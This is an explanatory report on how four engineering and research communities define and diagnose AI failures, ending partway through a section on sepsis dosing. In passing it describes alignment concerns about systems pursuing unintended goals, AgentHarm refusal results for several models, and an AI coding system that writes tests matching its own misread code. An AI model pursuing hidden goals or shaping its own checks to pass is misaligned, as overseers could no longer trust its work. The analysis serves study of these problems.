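# How requirements engineers, safety engineers, machine learning researchers and alignment researchers frame AI failure

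## Who are the four communities, and what does each call a failure?

An AI failure is an event in which an artificial intelligence system does something harmful or unwanted, such as a car's braking system missing a pedestrian, a chatbot inventing a court case, or a hiring tool ranking women below equally qualified men. Four communities explain these failures differently. Requirements engineers look for a requirement that someone got wrong or left out. Safety engineers look for a hazard that nobody controlled. Machine learning researchers suspect that the model did well on its training data but badly on new inputs. Alignment researchers suspect that the system has a goal nobody intended.

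A framing here is a community's usual explanation of what went wrong, which also determines what its members measure and repair. For example, if the problem with the braking system is a missing requirement, someone has to talk to the people who use the road, but if it is a gap in the training data, someone has to collect more pictures of children.

### How developers make a learned component

Most of these systems contain at least one part that nobody programmed in the ordinary sense. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automatic brake with two components. The pedestrian detector is a machine learning model that learned its behavior from data, and no programmer wrote a description of what a pedestrian looks like. The braking controller is conventional software. A programmer wrote its rule, which applies the brakes when the detector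 reports a pedestrian within a preset safety threshold.

To make such a detector, developers first collect a large set of camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians. They then choose an objective, a formula that scores how far the model's answers are from the marked ones. In this kind of learning, the score is called the loss. During training, a program feeds the model some images, computes the loss, shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Finally, developers test the model on images they held back from training and count its mistakes. Real projects have more stages. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) cites a sequence of nine, drawn from the experience of teams at Microsoft, that begins with requirements for the model and ends with monitoring after release.

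Reinforcement learning uses no marked answers. The system acts, a formula called the reward scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes the first stage of training for language models, the kind behind chatbots. In this stage, called pre-training, the model practices predicting the next word over a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task and takes far less time, or leave it as it is and describe the task in the input, known as the prompt.

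People make choices at each of these steps, and most of the choices replace something they want with something they can measure, called a proxy. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that qualities such as fairness and robustness cannot be observed directly, so developers translate them into datasets and metrics. For the brake, a low loss on marked images is a proxy for seeing pedestrians, which is itself a proxy for not hitting them.

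### Error, fault and failure

Engineers had a vocabulary for breakdowns long before their systems included learned components. The usual reference is the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, *Systems and software engineering* (2017). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the standard's three central terms as follows.

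- An **error** is a human action that produces an incorrect result, or an erroneous state of the system.
- A **fault** is the manifestation of an error in the software.
- A **failure** occurs when a system stops being able to carry out a function required of it, or cannot stay within the limits that its specification sets. Running into a fault can bring one about.

Suppose a programmer writing a car's braking code types 3 meters where the design calls for 30. The typing mistake is the error, the wrong number in the code is the fault, and the car braking too late is the failure.

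Khlaaf warns that standards and industries do not use these words consistently. In the scheme associated with the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adopts, a fault is the cause, an error is the bad internal state that results, and a failure happens when that state alters the service users receive. "Error" is easy to misread because, according to *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016), "error" in the IEEE software engineering glossary corresponds to "fault" in Laprie's scheme. Below, these words have the meanings given in standard 24765 unless a source uses them differently.

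All these schemes put failure at the end of the chain, and all of them need a standard to judge it by. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, a reference page for systems engineers, lists three official definitions, which measure failure against a required function, a specified limit or a specification. These definitions work for the mistyped 30 meters. They are harder to apply when a detector reaches a low loss and passes its test, but then misses a small child in bad weather and the car hits the child. (Bennaceur and colleagues found cases of roughly this sort when they ran their brake in a driving simulator.) No part broke, the code ran as written, and training lowered the loss on the images supplied, as intended. If nobody set a limit for small children in bad weather, the system did not exceed one, so it is hard to say under the strict wording that anything failed.

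The difficulty is older than machine learning. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, also defines failure as the loss of an ability to perform a required function, and its entry *failure* (2020) includes a note that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. A program does not lose an ability the way a valve does when it sticks after years of good service, because whatever is wrong with the program was there when it shipped.

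Writers on AI have mostly responded by broadening the definition of failure from a breach of specification to behavior that misses someone's expectations or that outsiders judge harmful. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) keeps the classic definition, a departure from correct service, but counts any behavior that misses "the expected outcome", such as text that makes no sense. Gao and colleagues count unintended, incorrect or unsafe behavior by an AI component if it does immediate technical harm. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) go furthest in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, where they include software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre on Chinese social media. They grant that it has exactly its intended effect, but list it because many Western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful.

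*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, takes a more relaxed view. It says that learned components have their own kinds of faults, in the structure of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set, but that they fail as most other software does, by giving an incorrect output for some input. This is persuasive for a pedestrian detector, because anyone who looks at the picture can say which output was correct. It is less helpful for a chatbot that advises a user on a divorce, where people may disagree about the correct output. This report therefore uses "failure" in its wide sense, to mean harmful or unwanted behavior in use, whether or not a written specification ruled it out.

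### The four communities

Requirements engineering took shape within software engineering from the 1970s, and it deals with programs that work as written but do not do what people needed. *Requirements Engineering* (Nuseibeh and Easterbrook, 2000) describes it as the process of discovering a system's purpose by identifying its stakeholders and putting their needs into a form that developers can analyze and build from. Practitioners interview users, observe workplaces and model goals. They do most of this early in a project, because a misunderstood or forgotten requirement costs more to fix later. After something goes wrong, they ask what the stakeholders needed and where that need got lost on the way to the finished system.

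Safety engineering is older, and McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace it to around 1950 and the risks of space flight and some military technology. Its early methods dealt with things that break, such as a structure that gives way or a chemical process that overheats. Work on software followed in the 1980s. Self-driving cars and other autonomous machines then made engineers consider harm from a machine that works exactly as its designers intended, which they had tended to assume would not happen. The community mainly studies what it calls safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. It studies a product in the place where it is used. The same humanoid robot poses different dangers among frail residents of a care home than among maintenance workers in a factory, and McDermid and colleagues would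 control them differently. After an accident, a safety engineer first asks which hazard (a condition of the system that can lead to harm) produced it, and which control should have stopped it.

Machine learning began in universities. Neuroscientists, psychologists and theoreticians built the first artificial neural networks before the field had a name, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Burden puts the turning point at 2012, when better hardware let researchers train much larger networks, and record results in image recognition and game playing followed. Machine learning researchers invent learning methods, train models and compare them, usually by their scores on shared tests. They prize generalization, which means performing as well on new inputs as on the training data. So when a model goes wrong in use, they ask how the new inputs differed from the training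 data and why the model did not generalize to them.

Alignment research began with speculation about machines that nobody had built. The mathematician I. J. Good had imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design its own successors, and in 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to create advanced AI that would be safe. It later turned from building such systems to studying their dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known illustration, a superintelligent system whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. A participant in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested the field's name to MIRI in 2014. According to Burden, the field was mostly theoretical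 until about that time, when it began to run experiments on neural networks. Its researchers now study how training shapes what a system pursues and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. When a system fails, they first ask what goal it was pursuing and how it came to have that goal.

| Community | What is faulty | Typical evidence | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineers | A requirement, an assumption about the environment, or the description of what the machine must do | A realistic situation in which the system breaks a requirement; what stakeholders say they need | Rewrite the requirement, state the assumption openly, or change the machine |
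| Safety engineers | A hazard without an adequate control, anywhere in the system, people and procedures included | A traced chain of causes from component or human action to harm | Backup components, barriers, monitoring, restrictions on use |
| Machine learning researchers | A model that does not generalize, or the data and objective behind it | Error rates on test data, especially data unlike the training set | More or different data, a new objective or architecture, retraining |
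| Alignment researchers | The goal the system pursues | Behavior where the intended goal and another one lead to different actions; study of the model's internal workings | Different rewards or feedback, closer oversight, further training |

### What "AI safety" refers to

"AI safety" sometimes means safety engineering applied to AI, but the term has other meanings too. Gao and colleagues write that the terminology has "fractured", and they start from the classical definition of safety in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems: freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury, or of damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find three other conceptions in use. The first, which they defend, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second chiefly concerns catastrophes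 that future systems might cause. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses that discipline's methods. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) observes that international reports often use the phrase even more loosely, for the management of every risk from advanced AI.

Whether the hiring tool that marks women down is a safety problem depends on how safety is defined. It is clearly one if safety covers all harms, a marginal one if safety is about catastrophe, and not one under IEC 61508, because it injures nobody and damages nothing.

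Khlaaf objects in particular to the use of "safety" for alignment. In her terms, making a system do what people intend means meeting a system requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm a system may do even while it meets its requirements. Her example is a self-driving car changing lanes before a turn. Moving into the proper lane is a system requirement, and not forcing other drivers to brake or swerve sharply is a safety requirement. A car could satisfy the first while violating the second. An alignment researcher might reply that nobody who asked for the turn intended the near miss, and that a full account of the intention would include the other drivers. That may be right, but somebody still has to consider those drivers, and hazard analysis is a method for doing that.

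Because so many groups use the phrase "AI safety" for their work, this report uses it only in titles and in accounts of what others have written. Elsewhere, "alignment research" means work on making AI systems pursue intended goals, and "safety engineering" means the older discipline. Neither term fits research on misuse well, such as studies of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is usually called AI safety.

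### Overlaps, and a fifth group

The boundaries between the four communities are loose. In *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), the requirements engineers Kaindl and Ferdigg took up the alignment researchers' central worry, a very powerful system whose goals do not quite match ours, and concluded that it sounded like a requirements problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that experiments on systems that learn the wrong goal could equally count as hazard identification, a safety engineer's task. One person can also belong to several communities. An employee of an AI company may train models, publish at machine learning conferences and think of herself as an alignment researcher. Measuring how often people cross over would require checking the publication record.

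AI ethics researchers form a fifth group. They work on bias, surveillance, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study of the community that formed around existential risk, notes that commentators often present the two groups as opponents, with the ethics researchers arguing for attention to the harms AI already causes. Some of their work is about preventing harm and would fit in the table above. The rest concerns power, legitimacy and justice, and begins by asking whose interests a system serves. Even if the censorship software on Scott and Yampolskiy's list met every requirement its operators set, worked as well on new posts as on old ones and pursued exactly the goal they intended, objections about whose interests it serves would still apply.

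## What do requirements engineers mean by an AI failure, and what does that leave out?

When a system does not do what people needed, the cause may be a fault in the machine, a mistake in what people asked for, or a wrong assumption about where the machine would work. In *Requirements and Risks*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Kang cites a 2007 US National Research Council investigation that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code. Most failures came from poorly understood requirements or from products that were hard to use.

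### Requirements, assumptions and specification

The field's usual way to locate the fault comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who in 1997 separated three kinds of statement.

- **Requirements (R)** describe what stakeholders want to be true in the world once the machine is running.
- **Domain assumptions (D)** describe what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- The **specification (S)** describes what the machine must do, in terms of the signals that pass between it and the world.

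The assumptions (D) and the machine's specification (S) should together entail the requirements (R), written D, S ⊨ R. This means that whenever the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirements hold too.

D is necessary because software affects the world only through its inputs and outputs. In Kang's example of a lane-keeping assistant, the requirement is that the car stays in its lane. The specification is that the detector finds the lane markings in the camera image and the controller sends the right steering commands. The software could meet this specification and the car could still drift if the camera were dirty or the steering wheel broken, so the engineers must also assume that the sensors are accurate, that the steering works and that the driver responds to warnings.

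A failure can therefore lie in R, in S or in D. The programmer in the earlier example, who typed 3 meters instead of 30, violated S. Doctors complained that IBM's Watson recommended treatments the local hospital did not offer. Someone probably left a condition out of R. Kang illustrates a failure in D with a simplified account of Lufthansa flight 2904, which ran off a wet runway. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing and should be available only on the ground. The software made it available only when the wheels were turning, because its designers assumed that wheels turn whenever, and only when, a plane is on the ground. The wheels did not turn on the wet runway, so the software worked as specified but kept reverse thrust unavailable when the pilot called for it.

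Kang also lists the less obvious problem that D and S may contradict each other. A contradiction entails every statement, so the check would succeed without guaranteeing anything.

On this account, several well-known problems with machine learning systems are broken assumptions. For example, customers' tastes change after training, or an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector misreads it. A predictive policing system changes the world its designers made assumptions about, because it sends patrols to certain streets, where officers then record more crime.

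### Goal models and obstacles

The relation is useful only once vague wishes have become statements that someone can check. To produce such statements, many requirements engineers use a goal model, a diagram that breaks a broad goal into narrower ones until a particular person or component can take responsibility for each. Bennaceur and colleagues use a method called KAOS for the automatic brake described earlier. Their top goal is that pedestrians cross safely. They break it into two narrower goals, that the perception component must always detect a pedestrian crossing and that the braking component must brake whenever there is one. They also include an assumption that the crossing is visible. The model can also include "soft" goals, such as braking smoothly, which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

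Engineers then look for obstacles, using a technique that Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier set out in 2000. An obstacle O is a condition that can arise under the present assumptions and specification and that rules out the goal (O ⇒ ¬R). Fog is an obstacle to detecting pedestrians, and an emergency stop is an obstacle to smooth braking. For each obstacle, engineers can replace the goal, weaken it, give it up or change the design so that the obstacle no longer arises. The process resembles a safety engineer's search for hazards, except that the goal need not concern safety.

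### What learning does to the specification

All this assumes that S is a document. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares two programs to show why a learned component usually has no such document. One computes tax deductions, and its description can refer the programmer to the relevant part of the tax code. The other transcribes speech. Its description can name the task, but nobody can write down the right output for every recording or say how many wrong words would make the program incorrect. Kästner writes that developers turn to machine learning because they do not know how to specify such functions. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* gives "pedestrian" as another concept that is hard to specify.

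Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instead that the specification of a learned component consists of the measures developers use to evaluate it, the values they will accept, the data it needs, and enough information about its context to justify those values. He illustrates this with two systems that find stop signs in images. The first collects pictures for a training set. Suppose it searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, and returns 400, of which 190 do. It has found 95% of the stop signs (its recall), but only 47.5% of what it returned is correct (its precision). That is acceptable because people will check the results, and they now have 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. The second system runs in a self-driving car. With the same scores, it would keep stopping for signs that are not there, and other drivers would run into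 the back of it. The two systems could share an algorithm and training data, so an engineer can only judge whether each is good enough by knowing its context.

This changes what kind of claim D, S ⊨ R is. Berry says that for an ordinary program, whether the code implements S is a matter of logic, although D and R always need checking against the world. When S includes data about the world, S needs checking against the world too, and D also includes the assumption that the data are accurate and representative.

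Berry suggests setting the threshold at whatever people achieve on the same task, which he guesses is about 99% for stop signs. A single overall figure can hide poor performance on a small group. If children were 1% of the pedestrians in a test set, a detector could miss every child and still find 99% of pedestrians. Developers can set a separate threshold for children, but only if someone has thought of children, which takes the kind of inquiry requirements engineers do.

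Kästner goes further and argues that machine learning is itself requirements engineering, an idea he calls "my pet theory" in his lecture slides *Model Quality*. On this view, gathering data corresponds to a requirements engineer's interviews, and one can ask of both whether there were enough and whether they were representative. It makes little sense to look for bugs in the implementation (what engineers call verification) because the training program generates it, and Kästner says that a wrong prediction is not necessarily a bug. The remaining task is validation, which means finding out whether the result is what users wanted.

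The analogy explains well why a detector that misses children is unlike a program with a typing mistake. The detector's failure is more like a requirement that was missed because nobody interviewed the parents. But the analogy breaks down in one respect, because a good written specification states which behavior to build, whereas many different models can fit the same training set. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 lecture from the course that accompanies Kästner's book, warns that a model that has learned the right concept and one that relies on a shortcut may reach similar accuracy on test data and differ only on images from another hospital. The lecture recommends writing down "capabilities", which are partial specifications based on knowledge of the subject. For example, adding "not" to a sentence should reverse whether a model classifies it as positive. *Causal Models in Requirement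 Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that engineers set out what they know about causes in the system's surroundings and use it to work out what data the model needs.

Such partial specifications can reveal many failures. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of six video models on road scenes, using 243 written rules about which labels can go together. One rule was that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every threshold the researchers set for reporting a label, at least 89% of predictions broke one or more rules. The researchers also trained models to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period cannot be lower than over a shorter one, yet two of the four kinds of model broke this rule for more than 99% of patients. The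 models' accuracy scores did little to reveal this, and the kind that scored lowest broke the rule least often. The models were trained without the rules, and some of the road data also broke them, so these are missing requirements in a fairly literal sense.

### What data scientists said in 2019

For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, two in research, one in the car industry and one in finance, about how they dealt with requirements. One regarded a model's predictive power as a functional requirement, a definition of what the system must do, but added that customers did not understand the measures. Another explained that a measure can easily mislead, because if 10% of the entries in a dataset are errors, a model that never reports an error is still right 90% of the time.

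European data protection law requires a company to get people's consent for specified uses of their data, which presupposes that the company can specify in advance what data it needs. One interviewee expected to need about 20 of 100 available features but could not know which 20 before training the model. He therefore had to ask for consent to use all 100, and the legal department then told him that collecting the 80 he did not use was illegal.

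Four interviews are too few to show how common such problems were, and Vogelsang and Borg presented them as a first step. They concluded that data scientists were making decisions that required knowledge of the business and its stakeholders, and that this was a requirements engineer's job. An international survey, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), similarly found that project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work. They recorded it mainly in notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists write and run code.

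### Learning requirements from crashes

REAL, a framework that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, is an attempt to do this work systematically when nobody can write a full specification in advance. Its users look for failures, work out which obstacle each one reveals, repair the system or revise its requirements, and then repeat the process.

To find failures in the brake, the researchers wrote a small grammar that combines a pedestrian, an environment and a behavior into a scenario. A search program generated scenarios, ran them in a driving simulator, and favored those in which the car did badly. A failure counted only if it happened under conditions that the car should be able to handle, which included 50% fog but not extreme fog.

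The detector was trained on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. In the first 25 runs, it was unreliable with both adults and children. When the researchers varied only the pedestrian's size, it consistently failed to recognize children with enough confidence to trigger the brake, but did much better with adults. Further runs varied distance, clothing and weather. The researchers sorted the failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog. They then tried five repairs.

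| Repair | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger detector | A bigger version of the same network | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55; time per image up from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds; late braking at short distances |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in previously failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog up from 0% to 100% |
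| Small update | Further training on 50 examples of failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; child and fog failures remained |
| Cautious braking | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Child collisions down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Revised requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence | Clearer promises about when the car will brake |

The 100% figure is partly due to selection, since the fine-tuning result covers scenarios in which the car had already failed. The fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. The 1,000 child examples came from the same simulator as the tests, while the original detector was trained on photographs, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to simulated images rather than learning about children. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the car's late braking with the larger detector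 to that detector's extra delay. But the extra delay is 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 2 centimeters, so something else probably contributed.

They also conclude that the brake needed coordinated changes to data, model, system and requirements, not just more data. The table supports this only weakly, because fine-tuning alone removed the child collisions and fog failures it reports, although the researchers also mention remaining failures related to clothing and weather. They concede that the results do not separate the effect of REAL from that of the repairs, which are standard machine learning and control techniques. They did not compare REAL with another requirements method or involve actual stakeholders. The experiment does show how a requirements engineer's records can connect a crash to an assumption ("pedestrians are visible") and then to a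 choice of repair. An engineer looking only at accuracy would have preferred the larger detector, which did not solve the problem. Cautious braking prevented most of the child collisions without changing the model.

### Agents and AI-written code

Two papers from the late summer of 2026 extend the approach to newer systems. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) discuss AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers. They imagine a hospital agent that mistakes a harmless irregular heartbeat for cardiac arrest and delivers a shock without checking whether calling a nurse would be safer. They want engineers to decide before release when an agent may carry on, when it must switch to a safer mode and when it must hand over to a person.

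Their method adds a "regret" score to a KAOS goal model. In their main example, a system that reminds elderly people to take medicine, the score is

min(1, P × U / T)

where P grows exponentially with the number of prompts the agent has issued, U rises when the resident answers slowly, refuses or gives up, and T stands for remaining trust and shrinks over time. (The letter U replaces the authors' S, to avoid confusion with the specification.) A resident who takes 15 seconds to respond when 5 is normal produces a score of about 0.27 after two prompts and 0.56 after five. At 0.6 the agent must interrupt what it is doing, and above a second, higher threshold it must call for human help.

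In 100 simulated runs with frozen sensors, this method missed no failures, while a comparison system that relied on sensors missed 96%. That difference was almost inevitable, because the comparison system had lost its only source of information. The researchers also generated all the events artificially.

Their second test used AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios in which someone asks an agent for help with something harmful. They applied the score afterwards to records of seven models' actions. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals rose from 84.1% to 90.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 95.5% to 100%. The other five models refused less than 7% of requests, and applying the score changed their refusal rates by at most 0.6 percentage points. Almohammadi and colleagues infer that their method strengthens safety training but cannot replace it. This may be true, but they tested those five models through ordinary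 chat and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" to identify refusals, so a reply that the model lacked the necessary tools counted as compliance.

A deeper problem with this test is that someone must already know what type of harm a request involves. The resident's response time has no counterpart in AgentHarm, so the researchers used a severity weight for each type of harm instead, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. With those weights, any cybercrime scenario crosses the threshold by its second step, whatever the agent does. And since every scenario was harmful, the test could not measure how often the method would stop a harmless task.

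In *The Specification Paradox*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that the better AI becomes at writing code from a description in ordinary language, the more the quality of that description matters. A human programmer who meets an unclear requirement may ask about it, but an AI system may simply choose one reading and build it. If the same system also writes the tests and documentation, they will match the code and repeat its misunderstanding. Sirqueira and Faciroli use the term "specification overfitting" for software that fits its description closely but misses the problem that people wanted to solve.

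The warning about tests is sound because it concerns the loss of an independent check, and it applies however capable the model is. Their claim that AI can't negotiate or fill in unstated aims is weaker. They don't test this claim, and they cite a model comparison in which more context raised GPT-4's accuracy on a compliance task from about 41% to 81%, but the models compared are now several generations old. Coding agents can ask their users questions, and a good enough agent might do part of the requirements engineer's job.

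### Where the framing falls short

Requirements engineering depends on someone being able to say what they want, and developers often choose machine learning because nobody can. The standard reply is that requirements can start incomplete because people revise them after failures. REAL is built on this idea, and Kang's procedure ends by returning to the first step if the check fails. It is a strong reply because even if nobody thought to write "detect small children in fog", everyone would recognize a collision with a child as a failure and could then write the rule.

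The reply works less well when failures are hard to recognize or too damaging to learn from. It also depends on which situations people search. The search in Bennaceur and colleagues' experiments could vary only what the grammar contained, so it could not have discovered a problem with dogs or with pedestrians who fall over. They also say that repeated revision may never settle, because a repair can expose or cause new failures.

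When D, S ⊨ R fails, an engineer can also restore it by changing the domain assumptions, D, sometimes without making anyone safer. For example, if the car hits people in 50% fog, the manufacturer can declare that it is only for use in lighter fog. That makes pedestrians safer if the car then refuses to drive in thick fog, but not if it drives anyway.

Conflicts of interest are another weak point. A passenger wants a smooth ride, and a pedestrian wants a car that brakes at the slightest sign of danger. KAOS can record both goals and show that they conflict, and most people would agree on which should win. Kästner's example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again is harder. One of its rules flags every man between 18 and 20. Defendants, courts and possible victims want different things from the model, and Kästner accepts that no model can satisfy them all equally. Requirements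 engineers know this and have long treated negotiation as part of their work. The danger is in treating a conflict as a gap in a document that better wording could fill. A finished requirement records which side won, but people who lost the argument, or never heard about it, still have grounds to object.

The framing is least useful for explaining how a model's behavior is shaped by training it to score well. D, S and R describe a finished machine and its surroundings, but not the search that produced the machine. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained models to recognize the disease in chest scans. The healthy scans in a common dataset came from children, so the models learned to tell adults from children. A requirements engineer can say afterwards that D included the false assumption that the data were representative. That is correct,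 but it does not explain why the models learned to use age, or help anyone predict which shortcut the next model will learn. Nor does it explain why 1,000 examples fixed the braking system and 50 did not. Some requirements engineers maintain that even a misaligned goal is just an unmet requirement, but naming the requirement does not explain how training produced a model that violates it.

Revising a system in response to its failures does not remove this problem and can make it worse. In each round of repair, engineers keep the changes that help the system pass the known scenarios, so those scenarios gradually become another target for the system to fit. After enough rounds, a car that passes them all may be safer or may only be better at those scenarios, and engineers need new scenarios to tell which.

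## What do safety engineers mean by an AI failure, and what does that leave out?

Safety engineers can start work before anyone has fully specified what a system should do. They start with the harm they want to prevent, such as a crash or an overdose, and work back to the conditions that could lead to it. To them, an AI failure is a path to harm that nobody blocked, whether or not any part of the system is broken.

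### From harm back to causes

*Safety*, a chapter in Kästner's textbook, describes how engineers identify hazards, look for what could cause each one, design mitigations, and collect evidence that the mitigations work. In the chapter's example, one hazard is that a sidewalk delivery robot goes too fast while failing to recognize pedestrians. This will not always injure someone, because the sidewalk may be empty. But the designers can control only the robot, not who is on the sidewalk. VTT, a Finnish research institute, includes this idea in its definition of a hazard, which must be a state of the system that its design can eliminate or control.

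Engineers then rank the hazards by risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Rough categories are usually enough. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose answers favor some groups of people over others. She rates the severity "critical", the second-highest of four levels, and the likelihood "occasional", which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The engineers then add a mitigation and rate the hazard again, repeating this until they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

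Engineers can make a system safer without making any component more reliable. *Safety* borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, about a pressurized tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure will be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high makes the tank safer, even with thinner walls. The chapter applies the same reasoning to machine learning. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but engineers still have to decide what happens when it makes one. They might require a person's approval, make the system's actions reversible, or set a limit outside the model that the model cannot override.

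The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. The case breaks this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so an outside auditor can look for weak points. Critics object that no rule sets how much evidence is enough. Auditors may also check the evidence without noticing that a hazard is missing from the list.

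### When parts break, and when they all work

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. For example, a stuck valve might make a syringe pump deliver a drug at the wrong rate. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to McDermid and colleagues, designers use such analyses to make sure that no single failure can create a hazard, often by adding a backup. The backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the original, as it would if a flood stopped both a pump and its backup.

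Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), also covers accidents in which nothing broke. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a computer, a pilot or a regulator, acts on a process and uses feedback to form a picture of its state, called the process model. This model guides the controller's next action, so a controller that works exactly as designed can cause an accident if the model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal in midair, so the computer switched off the thrusters and the lander crashed. Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, describe software that shut down a lander's engines 40 meters above the surface.

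The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, which Kang used to illustrate a false domain assumption, also fits this model, because the software worked as specified but treated a plane on the runway as still airborne. Thomas (2018) adds that the software checked for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear leg as well as for turning wheels, and that the plane touched down on one side first in a crosswind. Reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, and two people died. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons. An analyst using STAMP would also ask what feedback the pilots had and who had approved the threshold.

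*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation explain the crashes at a technical level. But the US House of Representatives also found financial pressure to compete with Airbus, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, a culture of concealment, and too much influence by Boeing over its own oversight. An FMEA worksheet, which lists failures component by component, would have had no row for any of these.

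Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives beginners directions for using it. Thomas (2020) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards that matter, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to those actions. Failing to take a control action can be unsafe, as can taking it at all, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or too late.

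### Random and systematic failures

Khlaaf argues that methods made for hardware do not suit AI. Hardware parts often fail at random, as when radiation upsets a circuit. Engineers have measured how often such failures happen, so they can calculate how long a part will probably last and how much a spare would help. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design or documentation and persist until someone changes it. Khlaaf says that estimating the rate of random failures in software is not technically feasible, and that the attempt would not reveal the design problems.

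Many software safety standards assign a safety integrity level according to the risk and require stricter development methods, such as more thorough testing, at higher levels. Khlaaf thinks this approach works poorly for machine learning. The design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so careful design gives less assurance about its behavior than it does for ordinary code.

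Her objection to failure rates is strong. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and a carmaker installs three copies. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same person about 8 times in a million. But identical copies make identical mistakes when they receive the same image, so the three together would still miss 2%. Three different models would do better, though perhaps not by much. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.

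The objection is weaker against FMEA used as a checklist. *Safety* recommends asking how every learned model's predictions could be wrong and what hazards would follow, which engineers can do without a failure rate. Khlaaf herself accepts FMEA for component defects, as one part of a broader analysis.

The two fields also accept very different rates of failure. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, note that safety standards may allow one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation, while machine learning developers often accept error rates of a few percent. For a self-driving car, that could mean many errors an hour. They add that the standards set targets for the whole system, so backups and other safeguards can close some of the gap, but concede that engineers still need ways to show that a system with a learned component meets such a target.

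### A treatment policy that changed doses too abruptly

McDermid and Jia illustrate their approach with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat severe cases with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they do not know the best doses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes an attempt to use hospital records to learn a dosing policy, a rule that chooses a treatment for any state a patient may be in. The developers used reinforcement learning because there were no agreed correct doses for a model to copy.

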